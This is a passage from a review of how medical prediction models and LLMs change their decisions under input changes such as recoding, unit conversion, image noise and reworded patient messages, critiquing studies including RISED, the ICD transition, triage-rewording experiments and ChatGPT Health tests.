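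Their experiments on outlining organs and tumours are better evidence because they compared training methods on the same task. The overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.048 after LoRA and by 0.025 after full retraining. Nine of the 15 most damaging changes were specific to medical equipment, so a test using only general edits like those of Young and colleagues would have missed them.

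*MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested models that match chest X-rays with their written reports. Noise hurt performance the most, even at mild levels, and performance also fell steadily as changes in brightness and contrast grew. Some of the models did relatively better at certain levels of blur, which the paper calls spurious and not a sign of robustness.

These results support Young and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary changes still matter, but they don't update the 30% figure for repeat photographs because they measure lost performance, not how many answers changed. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) counts changed answers for two vision-language models given medical images with slight blur, shifts in contrast or small rotations. Before the test, the researchers removed every question that a model could answer from the text alone. Those answers would stay the same however much the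 image changed, so counting them would make the model look more robust than it is.

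## The same patient record coded in a different way

A patient's record can change even when the patient's condition does not, because hospitals have several ways to write down the same fact. Until October 2015, American hospitals recorded type 2 diabetes without complications as 250.00, a code from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). Since then they have used E11.9, from the tenth revision (ICD-10). One laboratory may report a blood glucose level as 126 milligrams per decilitre, and another may report it as 7 millimoles per litre. For the same patient, one clerk may enter the code for diabetes with kidney disease, while another enters a general code for diabetes.

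The patient is the same in each pair, but the model receives different input. A model built for glucose in mg/dL would treat a value of 7 recorded in mmol/L as an emergency. Converting units clearly preserves the meaning because no information is lost, so the decision should stay the same. Using the general diabetes code is less clear because it omits the kidney disease. A different risk estimate may then be right, as it may be when a test result is missing.

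Bellibatlu and colleagues designed RISED partly to catch such problems before a model reaches patients. They published it in May 2026 with free software that runs the checks. One of its five parts, Reliability, deals with changes to the input.

### The Reliability test

The tester chooses a set of perturbations, called the battery, and calculates two results for each one while the model and the decision threshold stay fixed. One is its flip rate. The other is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the patients' scores before and after the change. If there are n patients without tied scores, and dᵢ is the number of places that patient i moves in the ranking, then

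ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

An unchanged order gives 1. The Perturbation Sensitivity Score, or PSS, is the average flip rate over the K perturbations in the battery:

PSS = (1/K) × Σ flip rate(φₖ).

An earlier version of the paper calls the PSS the Judge Sensitivity Score. To pass, a model needs a PSS below 0.05 and a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for every perturbation. The two requirements detect different faults, because rank correlation, like AUROC, is unaffected by any change that leaves the patients in the same order, even if it flips many decisions.

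A PSS from a few patients could fall below 0.05 by chance, so the verdict depends on a confidence interval. The software draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It does this 1,000 times, recalculating the PSS each time. The spread of the results, after a correction for skew, gives a 95% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is below 0.05 and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes 0.05, the verdict is "inconclusive". RISED runs eight such tests, so a failure counts only if it still holds after a correction for multiple testing.

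Suppose a tester tries three perturbations on 1,000 patients.

| Perturbation | Decisions that change | Flip rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more general diagnosis code | 20 | 2% | 0.99 |
| Glucose in other units | 90 | 9% | 0.96 |
| ICD-10 codes in place of ICD-9 | 10 | 1% | 0.99 |

The PSS is (0.02 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.04. If no patient's decision changes under more than one perturbation, the interval runs from about 0.033 to 0.047, and the model passes. With the same flip rates in 200 patients, the interval would run from about 0.025 to 0.055, and the result would be inconclusive.

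The pass is not very reassuring. The change of units flips 9% of decisions, and a hospital about to change its units would care about that figure, not the average. For 12% of patients, at least one change in the battery flips the decision. A tester could also lower the PSS by adding perturbations that hardly affect the model.

### Results on four datasets

The main demonstration uses 10,000 artificial patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated each patient's outcome from random noise and the same facts the model receives. As they point out, the model's AUROC of 0.961 therefore reflects how they made the data rather than medical skill. They tested the model on 2,000 of the patients, using a decision threshold of 50%.

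| Change to the input | Flip rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 5% | 9.8% | 0.985 |
| Random noise, 10% | 10.1% | 0.972 |
| Age raised by 5% | 2.5% | 0.985 |
| Age raised by 6% | 3.4% | 0.984 |

The average is 0.064, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.070, so the model fails. It passes on rank correlation, but that measure is insensitive here, because a correlation of 0.985 went with a flip rate of 9.8% in one row and 2.5% in another.

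Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the flips to a small group of patients near the threshold, but their figures suggest a larger problem. Only 72 of the 2,000 patients had scores within five percentage points of the threshold, yet the stronger noise flipped about 202 decisions. At least 130 patients' scores must therefore have moved by more than five points.

They also tested the same type of model on real data. The Cleveland data come from heart patients in the 1980s. Diabetes 130 contains records from 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008, and the model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. In the 2024 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), American adults reported whether they had ever had coronary heart disease or a heart attack.

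| Data | Test cases | AUROC | PSS (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients | 2,000 | 0.961 | 0.064 (0.058–0.070) | Fail |
| Cleveland | 61 | 0.867 | 0.078 (0.041–0.123) | Inconclusive |
| Diabetes 130 | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.0004 (0.0002–0.0006) | Pass |
| NHIS 2024 | 1,950 | 0.836 | 0.011 (0.008–0.015) | Pass |

The Cleveland model had the highest PSS, but 61 patients are too few for a verdict. The Diabetes 130 result amounts to about eight flips per perturbation among nearly 20,000 hospital stays. (Its interval is somewhat too narrow, because the software resampled stays and some patients had more than one.)

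The model may appear this stable only because it predicted "no" for almost everybody. A flip requires a positive decision either before or after the change, so the flip rate can't exceed the share of patients flagged before plus the share flagged after. A model with an AUROC of 0.636 seldom separates patients well enough to justify a predicted risk above 50% for an uncommon event. If the test on Diabetes 130 also used the 50% threshold, there were few positive decisions to flip. The NHIS result may have the same explanation, since only 7.5% of those respondents had the outcome, compared with 30% of the artificial patients. A PSS is hard to interpret without knowing the share of patients the model flags.

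The comparison between model types is more convincing because the patients and the battery of tests stay the same. XGBoost, the model in the results above, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Model, on the artificial patients | AUROC | PSS | Reliability verdict | Most decisions changed by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 0.064 | Fail | 19.9% |
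| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 0.027 | Pass | 18.6% |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 0.019 | Pass | 30.6% |

XGBoost and the random forest had almost the same AUROC, but XGBoost's decisions flipped more than three times as often. This is the best evidence that the test detects differences that an ordinary evaluation misses.

### Moving the threshold is a different test

The last column comes from another part of RISED, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call Sensitivity. (It has nothing to do with sensitivity in the usual medical sense.) This test leaves the input alone and moves the decision threshold from τ₀ to τ:

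threshold flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[decision on xᵢ at τ₀ ≠ decision on xᵢ at τ].

Both decisions use the same score, so the patients whose decisions change are exactly those with scores between the two thresholds. The software tries 17 thresholds from 10% to 90%. A model fails if any of them changes more than 10% of the decisions made at the reference threshold, which was 50% for the artificial patients. XGBoost failed because moving the threshold to 10% changed 19.9% of its decisions. Small moves had little effect, as moving it to 45% changed 2.0% of decisions and moving it to 55% changed 1.6%.

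A hospital that lowers its threshold from 50% to 10% wants to flag more patients, so the decisions should change. Failing this test is therefore not a sign of instability in the sense used in this report. The figure is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how many extra alerts the staff would have to handle.

The pass mark is also very strict. To pass with a reference threshold of 50%, a model can give at most 10% of patients a score between 10% and 50%, and at most another 10% a score between 50% and 90%, so at least 80% must score below 10% or above 90%. A well-calibrated model for a condition that is hard to predict would fail because it correctly gives many patients intermediate risks. Models failed on all four datasets, including Diabetes 130, where moving the threshold changed up to 49.1% of decisions.

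The random forest was the most stable of the three models when the input changed but the most affected when the threshold moved, so the two results need separate names.

### What the battery left out

Bellibatlu and colleagues begin with diagnosis codes, units and record systems, but the battery they used on the artificial patients contains no real recoding. They acknowledge that random noise is a baseline and not a final clinical battery, and they expect coding transitions and unit changes to cause most of the variation in real use. They still conclude from the PSS of 0.064 that a change as minor as a new version of a record system would alter which patients get flagged. That may well be true, but they didn't test any change of that kind.

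Adding noise to a model's inputs is a poor way to test how it handles recoding. The effects of noise partly cancel across the inputs, as they do across the pixels of an image, whereas a recoding changes the same input in the same way for every patient it affects. A recoding can also change a value by far more than 10%. Converting glucose from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, for example, divides the number by 18. Noise also makes little sense for a diagnosis that the record stores as 1 or 0.

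The changes to age are meant to imitate differences in how hospitals record it, such as age at enrolment or at the current visit. But raising an age of 80 by 5% gives 84, and an 84-year-old usually has a higher risk, so some of the flips may be correct responses to an older patient.

The choice of battery can determine whether a model passes. XGBoost's PSS would have been about 0.030, a pass, with only the two age changes, but about 0.100, twice the limit for a pass, with only the two noise levels. The confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, because the software resamples the patients but keeps the same battery. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and ask anyone who reports a PSS to report the battery with it.

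It is also unclear how much noise to add. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, choose between models that perform about equally well by scoring each on many noisy copies of the validation data and preferring the one that keeps a high score. Assuming a hospital could treat only 10% of patients, this method picked the better model for new cervical cancer data in 60% of trials, ordinary validation did so in 27%, and the rest were ties. However, they had tuned the noise to give their method the largest advantage, and the best level was 0.01 on those data but 0.2 to 0.3 on breast cancer data. They conclude that no level suits every dataset and that experts may need to match the noise to real variation in clinical measurements.

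The 5% pass mark is a convention too. Bellibatlu and colleagues borrowed it from the decision error that researchers commonly tolerate when validating prediction models, and they state that no published evidence supports it for changes to the input. When they tried other marks, XGBoost still failed at 2.5% and passed at 10%. They report an inconclusive verdict at 7.5%, but their own rule would make it a pass, because the whole interval (0.058 to 0.070) is below 0.075.

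A single limit on the flip rate for all uses is hard to defend. A rate of 4% might be acceptable for a model that decides who gets a reminder letter. For ADNEX, it would mean that 4 women in 100 had a different operation because of how someone entered their data.

### When a hospital really changed its codes

Better evidence on recoding comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which has changed its records in two ways that researchers could study. In 2008 its intensive care units replaced one record system with another, and every measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used 21,877 intensive-care stays from before and after the switch. Its models used a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care. Every year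 the researchers retrained each model on all the earlier records and tested it on the next year's patients.

In one version of the experiment, the models received 181 measurements under their original identifiers. For a model trained on the old system, the heart rate input, item 211, was empty in every new record. Heart rate now appeared under item 220045, which had been empty in the training data. In the other version, the researchers used expert knowledge to group the measurements into 68 clinical concepts with common units, so items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one.

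| Model | Original identifiers | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that also tracks missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients, so a change in who came to intensive care can't by itself explain the difference between them. When the models were retrained with the original identifiers, GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new records, and most of the other models didn't recover quickly either.

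An ordinary evaluation would have missed much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues mixed patients from all years in the training and test data, the random forest with the original identifiers had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 on patients from future years.

The same hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied the effect on sepsis prediction. They had no access to Epic's model, so they built their own from the types of input that Epic is known to use. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, and then trained both again without the nine inputs that relied on ICD codes, such as diabetes and heart failure. These are the AUROCs:

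| Test years | Network with codes | Network without codes | Regression with codes | Regression without codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.715 |
| 2011–2013 | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.701 | 0.702 |
| 2014–2016 | 0.578 | 0.721 | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.525 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.633 |

The network with codes was little better than guessing by the end. It had learned only ICD-9 codes, so it couldn't use a diagnosis recorded in ICD-10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of the decline, and the network's results support that conclusion. But the regression's AUROC fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so something else must have caused that fall.

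One possible explanation is a change in medical practice. In later years, doctors took fewer samples for microbiology tests in the first ten hours of intensive care. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors take these samples, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

One remedy is to group identifiers by clinical concept. This worked well for Nestor and colleagues, but people had to define the groups by hand for that one database. Automatic grouping based on the items' written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but it didn't help the other two models recover. Another remedy is to leave out the diagnosis codes. When Yang and colleagues mixed patients from all years, this lowered their network's AUROC only from 0.787 to 0.783, but it lowered the regression's from 0.724 to 0.669.

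A developer could also train on both versions of the codes. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, did this for a model that reads clinical documents and assigns ICD-10 codes. Adding documents with ICD-9 codes to the training data improved its F1 score on 18,000 rare codes by 27%. But that model outputs codes, so the result doesn't show that a risk model, which takes codes as input, would keep its decisions when the codes change.

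Both Boston studies compare earlier patients with later ones, so neither can give a flip rate, the share of people who would have received a different decision if the hospital had coded the same record in the other system. A tester would need both versions of each record, and translation between them isn't always exact, because ICD-10 has far more codes than ICD-9 and one ICD-9 code may correspond to several in ICD-10. Bellibatlu and colleagues give priority to tests on MIMIC-IV, the public database that Yang and colleagues used, because it contains diagnosis codes from both systems.

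## Patient messages reworded before triage

A diagnosis code has at most a few equivalents, but patients can describe the same symptoms in many ways. Some write in capitals, some make typing errors, and some sound frightened or unsure. Many people now ask LLMs for triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. Three experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether the advice depends on details of the message that have little to do with the illness.

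### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a short medical summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum. They had already removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, such as ovarian cancer. They made nine altered versions of each text. In four, an LLM swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or rewrote the message in "uncertain" or "colourful" language. In the other five, simple programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the text to all capitals or all lower case.

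In one example, a patient on cancer treatment reports a rash and asks whether it is a side effect. The uncertain version adds "I think", "perhaps" and "I'm not sure", and the colourful version opens with "Oh god".

Four models answered each message in free text: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The researchers reduced each reply to three yes-or-no recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a resource such as a test or referral. Because LLM replies also vary between identical runs, they subtracted that variation:

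extra changes = (changes between original and altered message) − (changes between repeated runs of the original).

The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column covers patients who needed more care but for whom the model's recommendation changed to managing at home.

| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit | Resource | Wrongly told to manage at home |
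|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

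Colourful language had the worst effect. But seven of the nine alterations, including ones as different as swapping the patient's gender and dropping a capital letter, changed the advice on managing at home by 5 to 8 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from changing the text at all, rather than from what the change suggests about the patient.

The gender swap shifted advice away from visiting a clinician. The advice changed 1.7 percentage points more often than between identical runs, but changes from "visit" to "don't visit" rose by 4.1 points. Both figures are shares of all cases, so changes in the other direction must have become rarer. Overall accuracy still stayed about the same, another case of gains and losses cancelling out.

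Some of the rewrites may also change what the message tells a clinician. A triage nurse who reads "Oh god" might reasonably wonder how bad the rash is. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, but they had no formal test that each one kept its meaning. Capitals and extra spaces avoid this problem, and they changed the models' advice too. The researchers also relied heavily on Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the tested models, to write the gender and tone versions and to extract the recommendations from every model's replies. They checked those extractions by hand as well.

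### Differences between women and men

Under most alterations, advice on whether to visit a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and women were more often wrongly advised not to go. Advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but women were more often wrongly advised to look after themselves. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

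The women and men in these collections wrote about different problems, and some problems are harder to triage, so the gap in errors between them doesn't show that the word "woman" caused the errors. Only the gender swap changes the patient's gender while keeping the case the same. The researchers also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found similar gaps between the guessed groups. That suggests the models respond to cues in the writing, but the guesses may also depend on the illness.

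Another experiment asked for diagnoses of 1,333 case descriptions, mostly from medical exams. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the altered case directly and by 7.6 points when it learned the facts over several turns of conversation. These drops are almost the same, although the paper describes the problem as amplified in conversation.

### The same question put to physicians

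The 2025 experiment couldn't show whether doctors would have been swayed too. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues added a comparison with physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026). They built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases, where a scenario is either the original text or one altered version. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations, and five LLMs supplied 226,191 responses. They used the same three recommendations as the 2025 experiment.

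This time there were four alterations: gender swapped, gender removed, colourful tone and uncertain tone. The tone changes were milder than in the earlier study. "Colourful" meant an occasional "really" or "very", with no exclamations such as "Oh god", so the two studies' results for colourful language aren't directly comparable. Only patients' own messages, from the Reddit forum and the cancer collection, got the tone changes.

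Physicians read a subset of the scenarios, with three reading each one and none seeing two versions of the same case. Their majority answer on the original text was used as the correct answer for every version. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on unaltered cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but its score fell by 10.1 points when the messages were reworded in a colourful tone. The table shows accuracy on the forum posts, averaged over the three recommendations.

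| | Original post | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

When messages were reworded in a colourful tone, the physicians lost 5 points, about the same as Llama and MedGemma. GPT-4o lost twice as much, and Qwen nearly three times as much.

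MedGemma's small losses are only weak evidence in its favor, because its advice was fairly stable but often wrong. Across all the unaltered cases it scored 74.2%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored about 84% or 85%, depending on the question.

The models recommended too much care in some cases and too little in others. They generally recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse, whereas the 2025 experiment had mainly found reductions in care. The same kind of change could have opposite effects in different cases. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models started to recommend a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary, but when a cancer patient with pain on swallowing did, four of the five stopped recommending the visit and tests that the physicians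 wanted.

In the follow-up, MedGemma was also 8.5 points less accurate about visits for female patients than for male ones. After the gender swap, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the originally female cases, although the text now described men. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so something else about those cases must explain most of it.

### Is the comparison with physicians fair?

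The physicians' own votes decided the correct answers on the original texts, which raises their score. Three readers either all agree or split two to one, so at least two of them always count as right. The physicians' score on these texts therefore can't fall below 67%, however arbitrary their opinions.

On an altered text, new readers face an answer that other people chose. Their score will usually be lower even if the alteration has no effect. Suppose every physician independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time. Scored against a majority that includes their own votes, the three readers average

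1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 91%.

The majority gives the usual answer 97.2% of the time, so a new reader agrees with it in

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8%

of cases. That is a loss of 3 points without any change to the text. The real physicians lost about 2 points when the gender changed, so there is no sign that gender swayed them. Their 5-point loss under colourful tone may also come largely or entirely from the change of readers.

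The models did not help set the correct answers, so this bias doesn't affect their scores. The direct comparison therefore overstates physicians' sensitivity to tone, but the scores of GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek still fell much more. It also overstates physicians' performance on the original texts, where a newly recruited physician would probably have scored below 90.5% and further behind GPT-4o.

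Gourabathina and colleagues had another concern. Perhaps a rewrite had accidentally changed the medical facts, and the models were right to respond. They therefore repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physician majority gave the same recommendation for both versions. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four alterations:

| | Overall | Visit | Resource | Manage at home |
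|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek | −14.2 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

(The paper's summary gives −12.5 for DeepSeek on visits, evidently a misprint, because its detailed results average −22.5 and only that figure fits the overall −14.2.)

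The physicians' +0.8 doesn't measure how stable physicians are, because the filter had removed every case in which their majority answer changed. At least two of the three readers were therefore bound to be right on both versions, so the +0.8 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's −3.6.

The number of cases the filter removed is more informative. The physician majority changed in 23% of gender swaps and 26% of colourful rewrites on the question about managing at home, and in 10% to 14% on the other two questions. These are high flip rates for panels of physicians. Some of the flips must come from different physicians reading each version, but we can't tell how many because nobody gave the original text to a second panel.

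The models' losses in the filtered cases are much better evidence. The filter used the physicians' votes, not the models' answers, so it didn't select cases the models had happened to do well on beforehand. It should also have removed many of the rewrites that changed the medical facts. A net loss of 22.5 points means DeepSeek changed its advice about a visit in at least 22.5% of these cases, and probably more, since some changes from wrong to right will have offset changes from right to wrong.

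The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that DeepSeek, MedGemma and Qwen lacked usable answers to some of the original exam cases, so the "before" and "after" groups in the gender results don't match perfectly. The forum and cancer messages seem to be complete, and DeepSeek's loss on visits under the two tone changes was still more than 21 points.

Some LLMs change their triage advice after small rewrites that do not change most physicians' advice. It is not known how much less sensitive physicians are to these rewrites. A fair test would need three separate panels: one to set the correct answers, one to pick the stable cases, and one to be scored. At least one panel would also have to read the original text a second time.

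Even then, physicians are an imperfect standard of comparison. As Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two messages mean the same. Physicians might recommend a visit for both versions of a message, but today for one and next month for the other. Physicians can also share a prejudice, and a model with the same prejudice would then look stable. Still, the comparison shows whether a model reacts to wording more than the people whose judgement it would replace or support.

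### When friends play down the symptoms

In January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions from the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). It ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added results such as blood tests and vital signs.

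Each vignette had 16 versions, one for every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or the text didn't mention race, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it included an "anchoring" statement in which family or friends minimized the symptoms. The system had to recommend one of four options: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

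Half the vignettes had one correct answer according to three physicians. The other half were edge cases, where two neighbouring answers were acceptable. A suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, could justify either seeing a doctor within two days or going to the emergency department.

In the edge cases, the recommendation differed from the one for the plain version in 8 of 240 responses without an anchoring statement (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The published odds ratio is 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. This doesn't mean that the advice was 11.7 times as likely to change. The share that changed rose fourfold, and the odds ratio from the raw counts is

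(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) = 4.5.

The published figure is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a single case and allows for differences in how readily cases shift. The interval is wide because there were few shifts.

Most of these shifts replaced one defensible answer with another, since Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the least urgent acceptable level. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which is odd if every statement played the symptoms down. Some statements may have raised alarm instead, which would explain the split. One of the journal's reviewers described them as "false reassurance/alarm".

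A relative's opinion doesn't change the patient's illness, so by one standard the answer should stay put. But the remark isn't quite meaning-preserving, because someone who can see the patient may know something that the message leaves out. In terms of probability,

new odds of serious illness = old odds × (how often people make the remark when the illness is serious ÷ how often they make it when it isn't).

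Suppose a patient has an 11% risk of an emergency, the threshold for sending patients to the emergency department is 10%, and relatives are 80% as likely to say "it's nothing" when the illness is serious as when it isn't. If a relative says this, the risk falls to 9%, and the advice should change. The same remark would lower a 60% risk only to about 55%, so a patient at that risk should still be sent to the emergency department.

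The results roughly fit this pattern. The statements had no significant effect in the cases with one correct answer, where the researchers looked for advice that was not urgent enough. But nobody knows whether ChatGPT Health gave the statements the right weight, because no physicians read the messages with and without them. The other study's measure would have been more useful here than an odds ratio.

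Race and gender had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule one out. Among patients who clearly needed care within two days, the system's advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses for patients described as Black and 14.3% for patients whose race wasn't given. The odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The figures for women and men were the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues say this doesn't demonstrate equity. Because the test compared messages that said "Black" only with messages that gave no race, it also can't show what would happen if a patient wrote "white".

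Adding medical results caused a more striking instability. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal ones, although normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line. For another patient the effect was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses with results and in 7 of 16 without. Across seven such scenarios, the banner's appearance had no clear relation to how serious the risk was.

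### OpenAI's reply and the reviewers' objections

Most news coverage focused on a different result, that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, that the company welcomed independent research and continuously updates the model, but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*, the company also noted that the study evaluates immediate triage decisions.

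That objection has some merit, because the prompt told the system to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. When a reviewer raised a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy vignettes are probably easier to triage than real messages, so the system is unlikely to do better in real use. They may be right about incomplete messages, but a system that can ask questions might recover the missing facts. Only a test with real conversations could show whether it would do better.

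Two criticisms in the journal's published reviews matter more for stability. One reviewer asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts, and they confirmed that they had used a single template throughout, so the experiment never tested whether rewording the request itself changes the advice. The same reviewer noted that most of the 16 conditions barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

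The 52% failure rate for emergencies comes from 64 responses about two conditions, and a worsening asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The researchers later tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the system triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. The result is alarming for asthma, but 52% isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate for emergencies in general.

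### Typing errors, missing words and words that sound alike

Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about tasks other than triage. They tested three models, which they call GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, on judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about medical notes. They added typing errors, replaced words with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "decease" for "disease") or deleted words, which they call redaction, and tested each change at three strengths.

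They report that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, or 56%, where "stable" means a loss of less than 5% of the original score. In the other 44%, the loss was larger. The 270 cases also count some experiments several times. For each sorting task, for instance, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 count as four cases although they describe the same answers. Counted once each, there were 72 experiments:

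| Change | Better | Stable | Worse | Lost at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words did the most harm, and at the highest strength it removed half of them. As with a missing blood test, a model can't be expected to give the same answer without the relevant facts. The spelling changes came closer to preserving the meaning, but at the highest strength they too went far beyond ordinary typing mistakes. The researchers cite an estimate that only about 14% of health searches contain a typing error.

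These results don't contradict the finding that typing errors changed triage advice. Joshi and colleagues measured average performance, so a model could change many answers and still count as stable. In one of their examples, a model had classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm" (a tumour), while the official label was "digestive system disease". When typing errors or other changes obscured "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the official label, which misleadingly counted as an improvement. A doctor would probably think both labels were right, and would see that the model no longer recognised a cancer because a word was garbled.

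### The age of the tested models

All the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The 2025 study used GPT-4 and Llama 3. Its follow-up appeared in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The ChatGPT Health results describe the product in January 2026, and the researchers' additional tests on 27 January may have used a different version from the main tests.

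Newer models are more accurate, but their advice may not be more stable. GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B on the original forum posts but less accurate when the posts were reworded in a colourful tone. Outside medicine, even GPT-5.5 did worse on some exam questions when meaningless words were placed before them. A hospital that wants to use a current model for triage would have to test that model on the reworded messages, and repeat the test after each update.

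## Medical questions paraphrased with the meaning checked

A changed answer isn't clear evidence of instability if the rewording may have altered the medical facts, as in the experiments with patient messages. To try to rule this out, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues reworded 200 medical exam questions in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) and kept only the rewordings that passed several checks of meaning. They then counted how often 16 LLMs changed their answers.

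### Why similarity scores are not enough

The usual automatic check is cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, and for two such lists u and v it calculates

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Texts with the same topic and mostly the same words score high even if they contradict each other. Alkaeed and colleagues give the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". Single words cause trouble too. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, chose synonyms by cosine similarity, and one of the examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope".

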